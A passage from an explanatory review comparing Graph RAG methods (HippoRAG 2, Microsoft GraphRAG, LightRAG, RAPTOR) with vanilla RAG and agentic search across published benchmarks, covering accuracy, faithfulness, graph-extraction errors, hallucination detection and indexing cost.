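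Han and colleagues tried two ways of getting some of this benefit. In the first, a language model sorted the questions, with factual ones going to vanilla RAG and ones that needed reasoning going to local search. With the 70B model, this improved on the better of the two methods by 1.1 points. In the second, the system ran both searches and put all the results in one prompt. That improved accuracy by 6.4 points, to 77.6%.

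However, combining the results made the system much worse at handling unanswerable questions. It handled 59.5% of them correctly, compared with 88.7% for local search. Across the whole test, the combined system gave about 165 more correct responses than local search, but it also made up about 88 more answers to unanswerable questions. That trade-off might be acceptable in a trivia app but could be a bad one in a system that answers questions about drug doses.

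With the 8B model, the combination was slightly less accurate overall than local search. Han and colleagues attribute this to the longer prompt, which a small model handles less well.

### Novels and medical guidelines

A common objection to these benchmarks is that their questions are too simple to need a graph. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, built a harder test called GraphRAG-Bench from little-known novels and American cancer-treatment guidelines. Its 4,076 questions have four levels:

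- Fact retrieval, such as which region of France Mont St. Michel is in.
- Complex reasoning, which connects several facts.
- Summaries, such as what role a Cornish boatman plays for visitors exploring the region.
- Creative tasks, such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article.

Three-quarters of the accuracy score depends on how well the facts in an answer match the reference answer, and the rest depends on how similar the two answers' embeddings are. A wrong answer on the right subject can therefore get some credit, so the score isn't the share of right answers. The table gives the scores with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, and vanilla RAG includes a reranker.

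| Task | Vanilla RAG, novels | HippoRAG 2, novels | Local search, novels | Vanilla RAG, guidelines | HippoRAG 2, guidelines | Local search, guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | 60.9 | 60.1 | 49.3 | 64.7 | 66.3 | 38.6 |
| Complex reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 50.9 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| Summaries | 51.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 41.9 |
| Creative tasks | 38.3 | 48.3 | 39.1 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 53.1 |

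HippoRAG 2's lead of more than 10 points on reasoning about novels is probably the best result for Graph RAG in any of these studies. Its prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens, close to vanilla RAG's 900, so the lead didn't come from supplying more text. Local search, which used about 39,000 tokens per question, did much worse than vanilla RAG on the guidelines.

One reason for caution is that vanilla RAG retrieved only five passages of 256 tokens, which is very little for a question that depends on several chapters. Another is that the questions came from linked triples that a language model had extracted from the text, much like the graphs that these systems search. The same concern applies to Zeng and colleagues' questions.

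Xiang and colleagues also measured evidence recall. On reasoning questions about the novels, the original HippoRAG found 87.9% of the evidence and vanilla RAG found 64.5%, but vanilla RAG's answers were more accurate (42.9 against 38.5). On the guidelines, vanilla RAG found more evidence than HippoRAG 2 but gave less accurate answers. Retrieving the evidence is not enough to produce accurate answers, and how a system presents it to the model may matter just as much.

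### Faithfulness in creative tasks

GraphRAG-Bench reports faithfulness only for the creative tasks. Xiang and colleagues conclude that Graph RAG is more reliable on these tasks, and most of their results support this. The next table adds scores with a second answering model, Qwen2.5 14B.

| Method | Tokens per question, novels | Novels, GPT-4o-mini | Novels, Qwen | Guidelines, GPT-4o-mini | Guidelines, Qwen |
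|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RAG | 879 | 49.2% | 52.3% | 36.7% | 53.8% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 1,008 | 49.8% | 52.2% | 58.8% | 39.3% |
| RAPTOR | 3,441 | 70.9% | 63.1% | 60.0% | 49.9% |
| Local search | 38,707 | 55.4% | 54.6% | 32.7% | 33.4% |
| LightRAG | 100,832 | 57.3% | 78.7% | 78.8% | 70.8% |
| Global search | 331,375 | 75.2% | 84.6% | No score | No score |

Global search was the most faithful method on the novels, although it had made up the most answers in Han and colleagues' test. The two tests measure different things. A statement counts as faithful if anything in the retrieved material supports it, and global search's 331,000 tokens of summaries support many statements. Global search had the lowest score on simple facts about the novels, 36.9.

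The task is also odd for this purpose, because retelling a scene as a newspaper article requires inventing a few details, and a model given five short passages must invent more.

HippoRAG 2 allows a fairer comparison because its prompts are about as long as vanilla RAG's. On the novels, the two were equally faithful with both answering models. On the guidelines, HippoRAG 2 was 22 points ahead with GPT-4o-mini and 14 points behind with Qwen. So neither method was consistently more faithful.

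The data do not reliably support Xiang and colleagues' claim that vanilla RAG gets much worse as a collection grows while HippoRAG 2 holds steady. Vanilla RAG's four scores for the smallest collection, a single novel, are identical to its scores on the medical guidelines, so they are probably a copying mistake. Across the two larger collections, its reasoning score rose from 41.3 at about 600,000 tokens to 43.2 at about 1.1 million.

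### Why the studies disagree

Across the studies, vanilla RAG is hard to beat on questions about single facts, and global search is a poor choice for them. Results differ on how much a graph helps with questions that combine several facts, and sometimes on whether it helps at all. Local search was slightly ahead of vanilla RAG on HotpotQA in Han and colleagues' test, but in Zhou and colleagues' test it scored 33.1%, against 50.8% for vanilla RAG and 35.5% for the model with no retrieval.

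Several differences could explain this. Zhou and colleagues limited the model to 8,096 tokens, fewer than local search had supplied on average for the news questions. They searched 66,581 passages and retrieved four items at a time instead of ten. They also seem to have built their graphs with the same small Llama model that answered the questions, while Han and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini.

Passage length can also change the size of a lead. When Zhou and colleagues cut HotpotQA's text into passages of 600, 1,200 and 2,400 tokens, HippoRAG's lead over vanilla RAG was under 2, 11 and 18 points, respectively. The last figure may be a result of the set-up, since four passages of 2,400 tokens don't fit within the token limit.

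The choice of model matters at least as much. Zhou and colleagues repeated one test from the ALCE question set with different models. The scores measure how much of each reference answer appeared in the response.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 15.5 | 31.2 | 35.0 |
| Vanilla RAG | 29.3 | 35.0 | 35.7 |
| HippoRAG | 21.6 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| LightRAG | 22.5 | 29.5 | 41.3 |
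| RAPTOR | 34.0 | 37.3 | 29.8 |

The ranking of methods depended on the language model, so results from one model may not help a developer choose a method for another. With the smallest model, RAPTOR came first, and HippoRAG and LightRAG did worse than vanilla RAG. With GPT-4o-mini, LightRAG came first and RAPTOR came last.

Graph RAG's advantage doesn't follow a simple trend with model size either. Xiang and colleagues found that HippoRAG 2's average lead over vanilla RAG on the medical guidelines grew from 1 point with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 5 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. Han and colleagues found that its lead on HotpotQA shrank as the model grew. All of these models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. A strong current model might need less help to connect two passages, or it might make better use of a graph.

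The ALCE scores also show how much models can answer from memory. Vanilla RAG nearly doubled the 8B model's score but added less than a point to GPT-4o-mini's. Llama 3 8B answered 49.0% of questions correctly with no retrieval and 50.6% with vanilla RAG on what appear to be the same news questions Han and colleagues used.

*GRACE* (2026) explains why this is a problem, using a question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. A graph may link Paris to France and France to the euro, but the model can already answer from its training, so a correct reply doesn't show that it used the graph. Results on public facts may therefore be a poor guide to performance on a company's private files, which the model didn't see in training.

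### Summaries compared with human ones

Han and colleagues also compared summaries of stories and meetings with references written by people, using ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with its reference. On a collection of stories, the 8B model scored 9.8 with both vanilla RAG and HippoRAG 2, 8.5 with local search and 5.5 with global search. Scores on all four collections were lowest with global search, even lower than with triples alone.

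This doesn't contradict Edge and colleagues, whose judge preferred global search for questions about a whole collection. Most of the requests here concern particular people or events, and ROUGE-2 rewards the source's exact wording, which favors methods that retrieve original passages. (A second measure, BERTScore, compares meaning, but on one collection it ranks triples alone well above vanilla RAG, so at least some of those scores look unreliable.)

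Han and colleagues then gave the same summaries to an LLM judge. The order of the summaries affected its verdicts most when it compared vanilla RAG with local search, and less when it compared vanilla RAG with global search. In the comparison with global search, the judge considered vanilla RAG's summaries more comprehensive and global search's more diverse. Edge and colleagues had found the opposite about comprehensiveness for corpus-wide questions. The diversity result doesn't confirm theirs, because the judge's instructions defined diversity as a globally inclusive perspective that suits an international audience, while Edge and colleagues had meant a variety of viewpoints.

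### Cost and the size of the collection

Graphs take much longer to build than a vanilla RAG index. For the news articles, Han and colleagues needed 135 seconds to build the vanilla RAG index, 5,560 for Microsoft GraphRAG and 7,702 for the graph of triples. Retrieval for the test took 1,249 seconds with Microsoft GraphRAG, 1,724 with vanilla RAG and 14,434 with the graph of triples. All three needed similar amounts of storage.

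The methods ranked in the same order by indexing token use as in Gutiérrez and colleagues' count, but the gaps were smaller. To index one novel of about 56,000 tokens, Xiang and colleagues used 116,000 tokens with RAPTOR, 591,000 with LazyGraphRAG and 655,000 with Microsoft GraphRAG. Microsoft's own version of LazyGraphRAG uses no language model before a question arrives, so Xiang and colleagues may have scored a different program.

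Global search is also slow. Zhou and colleagues found that it took almost nine minutes per corpus-wide question about the news, compared with nine seconds for vanilla RAG.

More recent work suggests that a simpler graph may be enough. *Geometric Gain Graph* links passages using only their embeddings, without a language model, and reports an F1 score on MuSiQue almost 5 points above HippoRAG 2's. *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (2026) recommends using just enough structure to find the right source passages, then answering from those. Evaluators preferred the answers from its system, which works this way, to LightRAG's on 93 of 120 questions, at 57% lower cost. Both results come from developers testing their own systems, but HippoRAG 2, which also answers from original passages, did well in independent tests.

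A graph also adds less when the embeddings are better. *LineageRAG* (2026) reports results for plain search with NV-Embed-v2, a stronger embedding model than the one Han and colleagues used. The top five search results contained 79.2% of the needed passages on average across three multi-hop test sets, and 93.4% on the easiest set. The paper's graph system still beat the leading graph methods by about 5 F1 points.

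*HVM-GraphRAG* (2026) found that three graph methods (RAPTOR, Microsoft GraphRAG and a variant of HippoRAG) didn't consistently beat BM25, a much older keyword search method, on documents that mix text with images and tables. The graph methods also often took longer.

Most of these tests use small collections. According to *Hi-Q* (2026), graph methods usually search a pool made from the passages that come with a sample of questions. For HotpotQA, that pool has 9,811 passages, while the full collection has 5.2 million. Building one method's graph for the full collection would have cost over $2,500, so the researchers left that method out. Results from the small pools therefore don't show how well a graph works on a collection hundreds of times larger.

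## Experiments on errors that enter through the graph

Any mistake a language model makes while building a graph, such as a missed entity, an unsupported relation, a duplicate node or a faulty summary, can affect every later question that depends on that part of the graph. Estimates of how many extracted triples are wrong range from 2% to almost 90%, mostly because researchers count errors differently. A curated graph, which people have built and checked, avoids many of these problems, but in a test on medical questions it added little to ordinary text search.

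### Missing entities

Han and colleagues checked how many of the answers to their test questions appeared in the graphs that GPT-4o-mini extracted. The graphs contained 65.8% of the answer entities for HotpotQA and 65.5% for Natural Questions. A system that gives the answering model only triples therefore can't supply the answer to about a third of these questions, however good its search is.

The search then missed many of the answers that the graph contained. On Natural Questions, the retrieved triples included the answer only 32.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for vanilla RAG's passages. Adding each triple's source text raised the graph method's figure to 61.5%, which is a good reason to keep the original passages, as HippoRAG 2 does.

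### Wrong relations

Reducing a sentence to a triple can drop a word that the sentence needs to be true, such as "not". *LinearRAG* gives the example "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity", which a model might turn into (Einstein, won Nobel Prize for, theory of relativity). An answering model that receives only the triple has no way to detect the error.

This kind of error was rare in *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), which examined 6,014 triples that its own system had extracted during 100 research tasks and found problems in 2.4% of them. In most of these cases, the relation was connected to the evidence but not directly stated there. Only 0.65% of the triples had no basis in the evidence, and another 0.27% distorted the direction or meaning of a relation.

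In *Dissecting GraphRAG*, Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026) got far worse figures when they compared extracted triples with human-written ones. They used medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles to test GPT-4o-mini, prompted with three examples, and smaller models trained on labeled data.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini, medical | Trained models, medical | GPT-4o-mini, Wikipedia | Trained models, Wikipedia |
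|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity mentions found | 80.8% | 89.1% | 76.1% | 88.0% |
| Extracted mentions that were right | 60.6% | 87.7% | 70.7% | 88.2% |
| Relations found | 90.2% | 70.2% | 18.7% | 58.9% |
| Extracted relations that were right | 38.2% | 66.0% | 10.8% | 66.5% |

The two papers define errors differently. *A Tale of Two Graphs* checked whether the evidence supports each triple. Nishida and colleagues accepted a relation only if it matched one on the annotators' list, and the medical list covers just one relation, a chemical causing a disease. A true statement therefore counts as wrong if the annotators left it out or if its relation has a different name. The share of triples that are false is probably much lower than the table suggests.

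The table also gives rough values for the chance that extraction keeps a link, which determines how often a chain of facts survives. If losses were independent, a chain of two links would survive 81% of the time at GPT-4o-mini's 90.2% on the medical abstracts, and 35% of the time at the trained models' 58.9% on Wikipedia. At GPT-4o-mini's 18.7%, it would survive only 3% of the time, but that estimate is too low for a search that ignores relation names, because an edge with the wrong name still connects the right two entities.

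### Names that refer to the same thing

Nishida and colleagues' systems also had to link each mention to an entry in a medical vocabulary or an encyclopedic database, so that different names for the same thing would share a node. They chose the right entry 85.5–90.7% of the time. The measure apparently leaves out mentions whose correct entry wasn't among the candidates, so the real error rate could be higher.

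*Less is More* (2025) argues that if a system never joins mentions from different passages, its graph consists of disconnected pieces, and searching it is no better than vanilla RAG. The failure to recognize "O. Finch" had this effect in the Kestrel Labs example.

*MemGraphRAG* (2026) traces duplicate entities to the common practice of extracting information from each passage separately, with no record of what the model found in earlier ones. Contradictions can enter the same way. If one passage lists 63 provinces for Vietnam and another lists 34, the graph may contain both triples with no indication of which is current.

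Graph methods also tend to retrieve more irrelevant text than vanilla RAG. On medical questions, *LinearRAG* reports relevance scores of 36.9–54.6% for material retrieved by graph methods such as LightRAG, compared with 62.9% for vanilla RAG. The paper attributes the lower scores to extraction errors, but even a perfect graph would link a passage to many others that don't help with a particular question.

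### A better model for extraction

Han and colleagues rebuilt Microsoft GraphRAG's graph of news articles with GPT-4o instead of the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. They left local search and the answering models unchanged.

| Graph built by | Answering model | Comparison | Temporal | Unanswerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 50.6% | 80.1% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 49.7% | 70.4% | 68.7% |
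| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 60.2% | 49.1% | 88.7% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | 66.6% | 58.5% | 81.1% | 75.1% |

With the larger answering model, the new graph raised overall accuracy by almost 4 points but made the system worse at recognizing questions that the articles couldn't answer. The system correctly answered about 123 more answerable questions but made up answers to about 23 more unanswerable ones. With the smaller model, it gave about 22 more correct answers and made up about 29 more, a slight net loss.

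The fuller graph probably made both models more willing to answer, as reranking and repeated searching did with vanilla RAG.

### Extraction, grouping and reports tested separately

Nishida and colleagues also measured how much each stage of building the index affects the final answers. Their human-made triples let them test the later stages on a graph with almost no extraction errors. They then replaced one stage at a time:

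- The triples came from people, from the trained models or from GPT-4o-mini.
- The groups were Leiden communities, single triples, or "neighborhoods" consisting of one entity and everything directly linked to it.
- The reports on each group came from GPT-4o-mini or from a template that simply listed every entity and relation.

The system cut the reports into passages of up to 100 tokens, retrieved ten by similarity and had GPT-4o answer. Each collection had 384 questions, such as which diseases two given drugs can both cause, and every question had at least two correct answers. The scores are the share of the correct answers that the system named, averaged over three types of question.

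| Triples | Groups | Reports | Medical | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Neighborhoods | Template | 56.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Neighborhoods | Template | 28.0% | 21.1% |
| Human | Leiden | Template | 24.4% | 22.9% |
| Human | Neighborhoods | GPT-4o-mini | 33.5% | 26.5% |
| Human | Leiden | GPT-4o-mini | 11.7% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Leiden | GPT-4o-mini | 4.8% | 14.5% |

On the medical questions, replacing the human triples with GPT-4o-mini's halved the best score. The other two stages mattered at least as much as extraction. GPT-4o-mini's triples with neighborhoods and templates scored 28.0%, more than twice the score of human triples with Leiden communities and model-written reports, a combination close to Microsoft GraphRAG's design. Vanilla RAG also scored slightly higher than that combination.

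Model-written reports lowered the medical score from 56.7% to 33.5%. Nishida and colleagues say that these reports often left out important facts and sometimes added irrelevant or made-up information. The scores don't show how much each problem contributed or how many statements in the reports were false. On Wikipedia, the reports made almost no difference when the groups were neighborhoods. For the Leiden communities, GPT-4o-mini took 46 minutes to write the reports for the medical graph and almost ten hours for the Wikipedia one, while the template took a few seconds at most.

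Results were similar with other language models. When the same model extracted the triples and wrote the reports, the medical score with neighborhoods ranged from 13.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 21.1% for Llama 3.1 70B. These models are all from 2024, and current ones should extract more accurately and leave out less.

The test suits the winning design unusually well because many questions ask for everything linked to one entity, which is what a neighborhood report lists. The researchers also generated the questions from the human-made triples, so the top-scoring graph contains every answer. One passage in the paper attributes the top score to the trained extraction models, but the detailed results show that it came from the human-made triples. On Wikipedia, one question had 2,264 correct answers, more than a quarter of the total for all 128 multi-hop questions, so it could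 strongly affect the average.

False answers also don't lower the scores. A system that names two correct diseases and three wrong ones scores as well as one that names only the two correct ones. The study therefore measures omissions much better than hallucinations.

### Smaller graphs with a fixed vocabulary

Another way to limit extraction errors is to decide in advance what the graph may contain. *Structure Over Scale* (Saouda, Bale and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Boston Consulting Group that first lists measurable quantities for a field, such as survival rates, and then builds a graph of how they affect each other. The system uses the graph only to select passages, so the answering model receives source text.

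On the cancer guidelines from GraphRAG-Bench, a version with 1,064 nodes scored 0.679 for correctness. LightRAG scored 0.673 and Fast GraphRAG 0.690, both with graphs about five times as large. The small graph did worse on novels, where cause and effect among measurable quantities does little to help follow a plot. Its clear practical advantage is that an expert could read a thousand nodes and correct them.

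In the same test, Microsoft GraphRAG's global search covered more of the facts in the reference answers than any other method (0.649) but had the lowest correctness (0.573). The correctness score penalizes extra statements that don't match the reference, so global search probably added many of them, perhaps because it draws on summaries. Some of these statements could still be true.

### A curated medical graph

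If extraction errors were the main weakness of Graph RAG, it should do much better with a graph that people had built and checked. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026), in *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, tested this on STaRK-Prime, a set of medical questions with text descriptions of about 129,000 diseases, drugs, genes and other entities. A curated graph links these entities with 8.1 million relations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to name the entities that answer each question.

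The paper reports its results as proportions, almost all of which match a whole number of correct answers out of 109. The table therefore shows how many questions each system got right with its first-ranked entity.

| What the system used | Right out of 109 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text descriptions | 67 | 61% |
| Text descriptions with each entity's direct relations added | 76 | 70% |
| Curated graph alone | 15 | 14% |
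| Text and a graph extracted from it | 61 | 56% |
| Text and the curated graph | 70 | 64% |
| Text, with query rewriting and reranking in a fixed order | 68 | 62% |
| Agent with text search, query rewriting and reranking | 71 | 65% |
| Agent with text search only | 75 | 69% |
| Agent with text search and graph search | 66 | 61% |

An agent here means a model that decides for itself what to search for and when to stop.

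Only the result for the graph alone stands out clearly. Adding the curated graph to text search gave three more right answers, and the text-only agent was one answer behind the best system. Even the nine-answer gap between plain descriptions and descriptions with added relations could be due to chance. The scores are also unstable. Removing duplicate documents from the text-only agent's context lowered its score from 75 to 69, and asking the same agent to reason at greater length gave 68 right answers, apparently out of 108.

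Retrieval from the graph alone probably failed because of the search, not because of false triples. A language model picked out entity names in the question, and the system then followed links from those entities for two steps, keeping at most 100 paths. But a question may describe an entity without naming it, such as a gene "involved in vesicle transport". The graph also averages about 63 relations per entity, so two steps can easily lead to thousands of paths, and the limit of 100 discards most of them.

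The best score came from simply adding the curated relations to the documents. For example, the document about the gene RDH5 gained a list of drugs that target the gene and diseases associated with it. An ordinary similarity search could then find the document through those relations, without following any links.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the extracted graph (61) and the curated one (70) to graph quality. But the extracted graph came from text descriptions that don't include the curated relations, so even perfect extraction couldn't have reproduced them. The two systems also used different search procedures. The comparison shows that adding a poor graph to text search may do harm, but it doesn't measure how much of that harm comes from extraction errors.

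Curated graphs also contain errors. *SAGE* (2026) examined failed searches on human-written STaRK questions and found missing edges and edges that pointed the wrong way. Other failures came from errors in translating questions into graph queries. On the medical graph, the model often chose the wrong type of entity or relation.

Some questions don't suit a graph. In a small test on business data in *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), Graph RAG got 6 of 15 attempts right on questions that required counting or adding up records. It often found the right entity but gave the wrong total. A system that wrote ordinary database queries got all 15 right.

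### Answers that the model received but didn't use

Chen and colleagues also compared the share of correct entities in the retrieved material with the share in the model's answers. In their largest setup combining text with a curated graph, the retrieved material contained 83.5% of the correct entities, but the answers included only 47.9%. A smaller search of the same graph retrieved 77.5%, and the answers included 48.2%, so retrieving more from the graph didn't make the answers more complete.

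Position in the prompt was part of the reason. The model used 94 of the 110 correct entities in the first tenth of the prompt, but only 1 of the 13 in the last three-tenths. The triples came after the documents, which put them at a disadvantage. The paper states that the model never used an entity that appeared only in the triples, but its figures imply that the model used 5 of 27 such entities. It used 131 of the 210 entities in the documents.

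Leaving out a retrieved entity is not always an error. When asked for an experimental drug for high blood pressure, in the singular, the model named one correct drug and left out the other 13, which is a good reply. When asked which disease could cause swollen gums, it named four of the 18 retrieved conditions, mostly the common ones. The benchmark required every matching entry, so the gap between 83.5% and 47.9% makes the model look worse than it was.

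The agent with only text search used more of what it found. Its searches retrieved 83.8% of the correct entities, and its answers included 77.4% of them. Its instructions asked for a ranked list of entities, which may explain some of the improvement. Adding graph search raised the average number of tokens per question from 237,000 to 466,000 and lowered the share of correct entities that its answers included to 71.2%.

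None of these scores measures hallucination directly. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the written answers contained false or unsupported statements, so a system with more correct entities could also have made more false claims about them.

### How models process retrieved triples

*Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 2 7B on simple questions about films. Each question came with about 20 triples, always including those that contained the answer. Roughly one answer in ten was still wrong, and bad retrieval can't explain those errors.

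The researchers then used two measures to examine the model's internal workings. The first, path reliance, is based on the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt affects the next word. It is the share of attention on triples that directly connect the question to the answer minus the share on everything else, averaged over the model's layers and the words of the answer. The median was 0.73, which means about 86% of the attention went to those triples.

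The second measure, semantic alignment, compares the model's internal vector for each word of the answer with its vectors for the retrieved triples. In symbols, it is

SAS = (1/T) Σ maxᵢ cos(hₜ, gᵢ)

where hₜ is the vector for word t, gᵢ is the vector for triple i, and the sum runs over the T words of the answer. A low score suggests that the answer has drifted away from the supplied facts, perhaps toward what the model stored in training.

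Li and colleagues divided 5,000 answers into four groups, at the median of each measure:

| | Low alignment | High alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Low path reliance | 22.2% wrong | 5.0% wrong |
| High path reliance | 10.9% wrong | 9.5% wrong |

Answers with low alignment were wrong more often in both rows, which fits the idea that the model had stopped relying on the triples. The evidence about attention is mixed. Li and colleagues describe heavy reliance on the direct path as a shortcut that leads to errors, but among answers with low alignment, heavy reliance was associated with half as many errors. That makes sense for these questions, because each needs only one step and the direct path contains the answer. These results are correlations, so they don't show that either pattern causes errors.

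Li and colleagues used the two measures to build a hallucination detector. They report its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance). The detector scored 0.83 on Llama 2 and 0.85 on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 0.69 and 0.50 for the best of six other methods. With Llama 2, it caught 52% of the wrong answers, and 56% of the answers it flagged were wrong.

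Most of that performance came from surface features such as the answer's length and number of commas. With the two internal measures alone, the AUC was only 0.66 for Llama 2 and 0.67 for Qwen. A bigger obstacle to using the detector in practice is that the researchers identified the direct path from the known correct answer, which a live system doesn't have. A developer would have to guess the path, perhaps from the model's reply, and the published scores don't measure how well that would work.

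## Experiments in which the model searches repeatedly or reads the whole corpus

Graph RAG links passages before anyone asks a question. In agentic search, a language model makes the links while it works on the answer, using the results of one search to write the next query. If the collection is small enough, a developer can also skip retrieval and put everything in the prompt. Either approach could make a graph unnecessary. In the largest comparison so far, graphs still helped a lot with multi-hop questions, but the graph methods had a much smaller collection to search.

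### The search loop

Most systems for agentic search follow the same steps:

1. The model reasons about the question and what it still needs to know.
2. It writes a query between two markers that the software recognizes.
3. The software pauses the model, runs the search and adds the results to the prompt.
4. The model reads them and either searches again or answers.

Repeated search suits the question about Kestrel Labs, because the model can read Orla Finch's name in passage A before it searches for her birthplace. But if it takes Mara Lind's name from passage D instead, the second search will find more evidence for the wrong answer.

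A model can also retry a failed search. If each search succeeds 80% of the time, one independent retry at each step raises the chance of completing two steps from 64% to 92%. Real retries help less, because every query may miss a fact that is worded unusually in the collection, and the model has to detect that the first search failed.

### Prompted agents

*Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies this loop to web search with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. Web pages are long and can disrupt the model's reasoning, so the same model first condenses them, in a separate pass, to what matters for the current step. As with community summaries, the answer is then based on model-written text rather than directly on the source.

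The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. Most questions in the first two tests are about single facts, and the other four tests are multi-hop.

| Test | One search | Repeated search | Repeated search with condensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 33.6 | 34.0 |
| TriviaQA | 65.6 | 62.0 | 63.4 |
| HotpotQA | 34.2 | 43.0 | 45.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 35.6 | 58.4 | 58.0 |
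| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 13.6 | 16.6 |
| Bamboogle | 55.2 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Repeated search barely changed the single-fact average (47.6 to 47.8), since one search is usually enough for those questions. It raised the multi-hop average from 33.9 to 41.8, and condensing brought that average to 44.0. Most of the multi-hop gain from repeated search came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions usually require linking two Wikipedia pages.

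*GraphSearch* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more rigid workflow. One example question is how many times plague occurred in the place where the creator of *The Worship of Venus* died. The system splits this into three questions (who created the painting, where that person died, and how often plague struck there) and uses the earlier answers to fill in the later questions. It then drafts a chain of reasoning, checks it for gaps and writes more queries if evidence is missing. It searches both passages and a graph.

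With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, adding this workflow to LightRAG raised the share of MuSiQue responses that contained the reference answer from 35% to 51%. Vanilla RAG with one search got 40%. On HotpotQA, the workflow raised LightRAG's share from 73% to 79%, and vanilla RAG got 72%.

### Agents trained to search

Small models often search badly when they only have a prompt to guide them. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, tried the Search-o1 method on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The model averaged 20.6% across seven question sets with Search-o1 and 30.4% with vanilla RAG.

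They instead trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, choosing when to search, and receives a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In one version, the model makes several attempts at each question, and training compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the two successes count as +0.75 and the six failures as −0.25, before scaling.

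Each attempt includes retrieved passages that the model didn't write, so training skips over them. The trained model averaged 43.1% when training skipped these passages and 34.3% when it didn't.

Some of the gain over vanilla RAG's 30.4% came from practice with this kind of question rather than better searching. A version trained without any search reached 27.6%, up from 18.1% for the untrained model.

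The reward also gives "I don't know" the same score as a confident wrong answer, so by Kalai and colleagues' argument the model should learn to guess. A correct answer gets full marks even if nothing in the retrieved text supports it.

Graph-R1 applies similar training to an agent that searches a hypergraph, a graph in which one edge can join more than two entities. For example, a single edge could link a founder, a company and the city where she started it.

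### RAGSearch and its unequal collections

Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, tested whether repeated search makes a graph unnecessary. Their benchmark, RAGSearch, compares vanilla RAG with five graph methods: Microsoft GraphRAG, RAPTOR, HippoRAG 2, LinearRAG and HyperGraphRAG. In the main comparison, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used each method in three settings: with one search, as a prompted agent and as a trained agent. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

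The table averages the scores on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, using whichever graph method did best on each.

| How the model searched | Vanilla RAG | Best graph method | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 25.2% | 52.4% | 27.2 |
| Search-o1 | 25.3% | 46.9% | 21.6 |
| GraphSearch | 33.0% | 64.6% | 31.6 |
| Trained agents (Search-R1 and Graph-R1) | 27.9% | 53.5% | 25.6 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that agentic search narrows the gap between graph methods and vanilla RAG, but the gap fell only from 27.2 points with one search to an average of 26.6 with the two prompted agents. It grew with GraphSearch, and it shrank with Search-o1 only because the graph methods got worse while vanilla RAG stayed the same. On the three single-fact sets, the graph methods led by 0.5 points with one search, about 1 point with Search-o1 and the trained agents, and 5 points with GraphSearch.

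The bigger problem is that vanilla RAG had to search all of Wikipedia as of 2018, while the researchers built the graphs from the passages that came with each question. HotpotQA supplies ten passages per question, including the ones needed to answer it, so its 7,405 test questions yield at most about 74,000 passages. Lewis and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia had 21 million. Vanilla RAG was looking for the same evidence among nearly 300 times as many passages, so the 27-point gap is very weak evidence of the value of a graph.

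Other comparisons found much smaller gaps. When Han and colleagues gave every method the same text, HippoRAG 2 scored 1 to 3 F1 points higher than vanilla RAG on HotpotQA. In Yang and colleagues' single-search results, the best graph method on each of the same three test sets beat vanilla RAG by an average of 7.6 points, though with a larger model.

The one-search baseline also looks weak. Vanilla RAG's HotpotQA answers contained the reference answer only 19.0% of the time. Jin and colleagues, also using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and Wikipedia from 2018, got 29.9% with vanilla RAG under exact matching, a stricter test.

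In a check of Search-o1 on HotpotQA, the retrieval rate was almost the same with vanilla RAG (79.4%) as with HippoRAG 2 (80.3%), but 33.7% of answers were right with vanilla RAG and 42.4% with HippoRAG 2. This gap is hard to explain by the size of the collection alone. The larger collection may also have returned more misleading passages, or a question may count as covered once one relevant document is retrieved, even if answering it requires two.

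Cost may explain the choice of text. In Fan and colleagues' measurements, building a graph from a million tokens cost $2.85 in model fees for HippoRAG 2 and $13.19 for Microsoft GraphRAG. LinearRAG, which builds its graph without a language model, had no model fees. At those rates, a graph of all of Wikipedia, roughly 2.8 billion tokens, would cost about $8,000 with HippoRAG 2 and $37,000 with Microsoft GraphRAG. Letting vanilla RAG search the small collection would have made the test fair for much less money.

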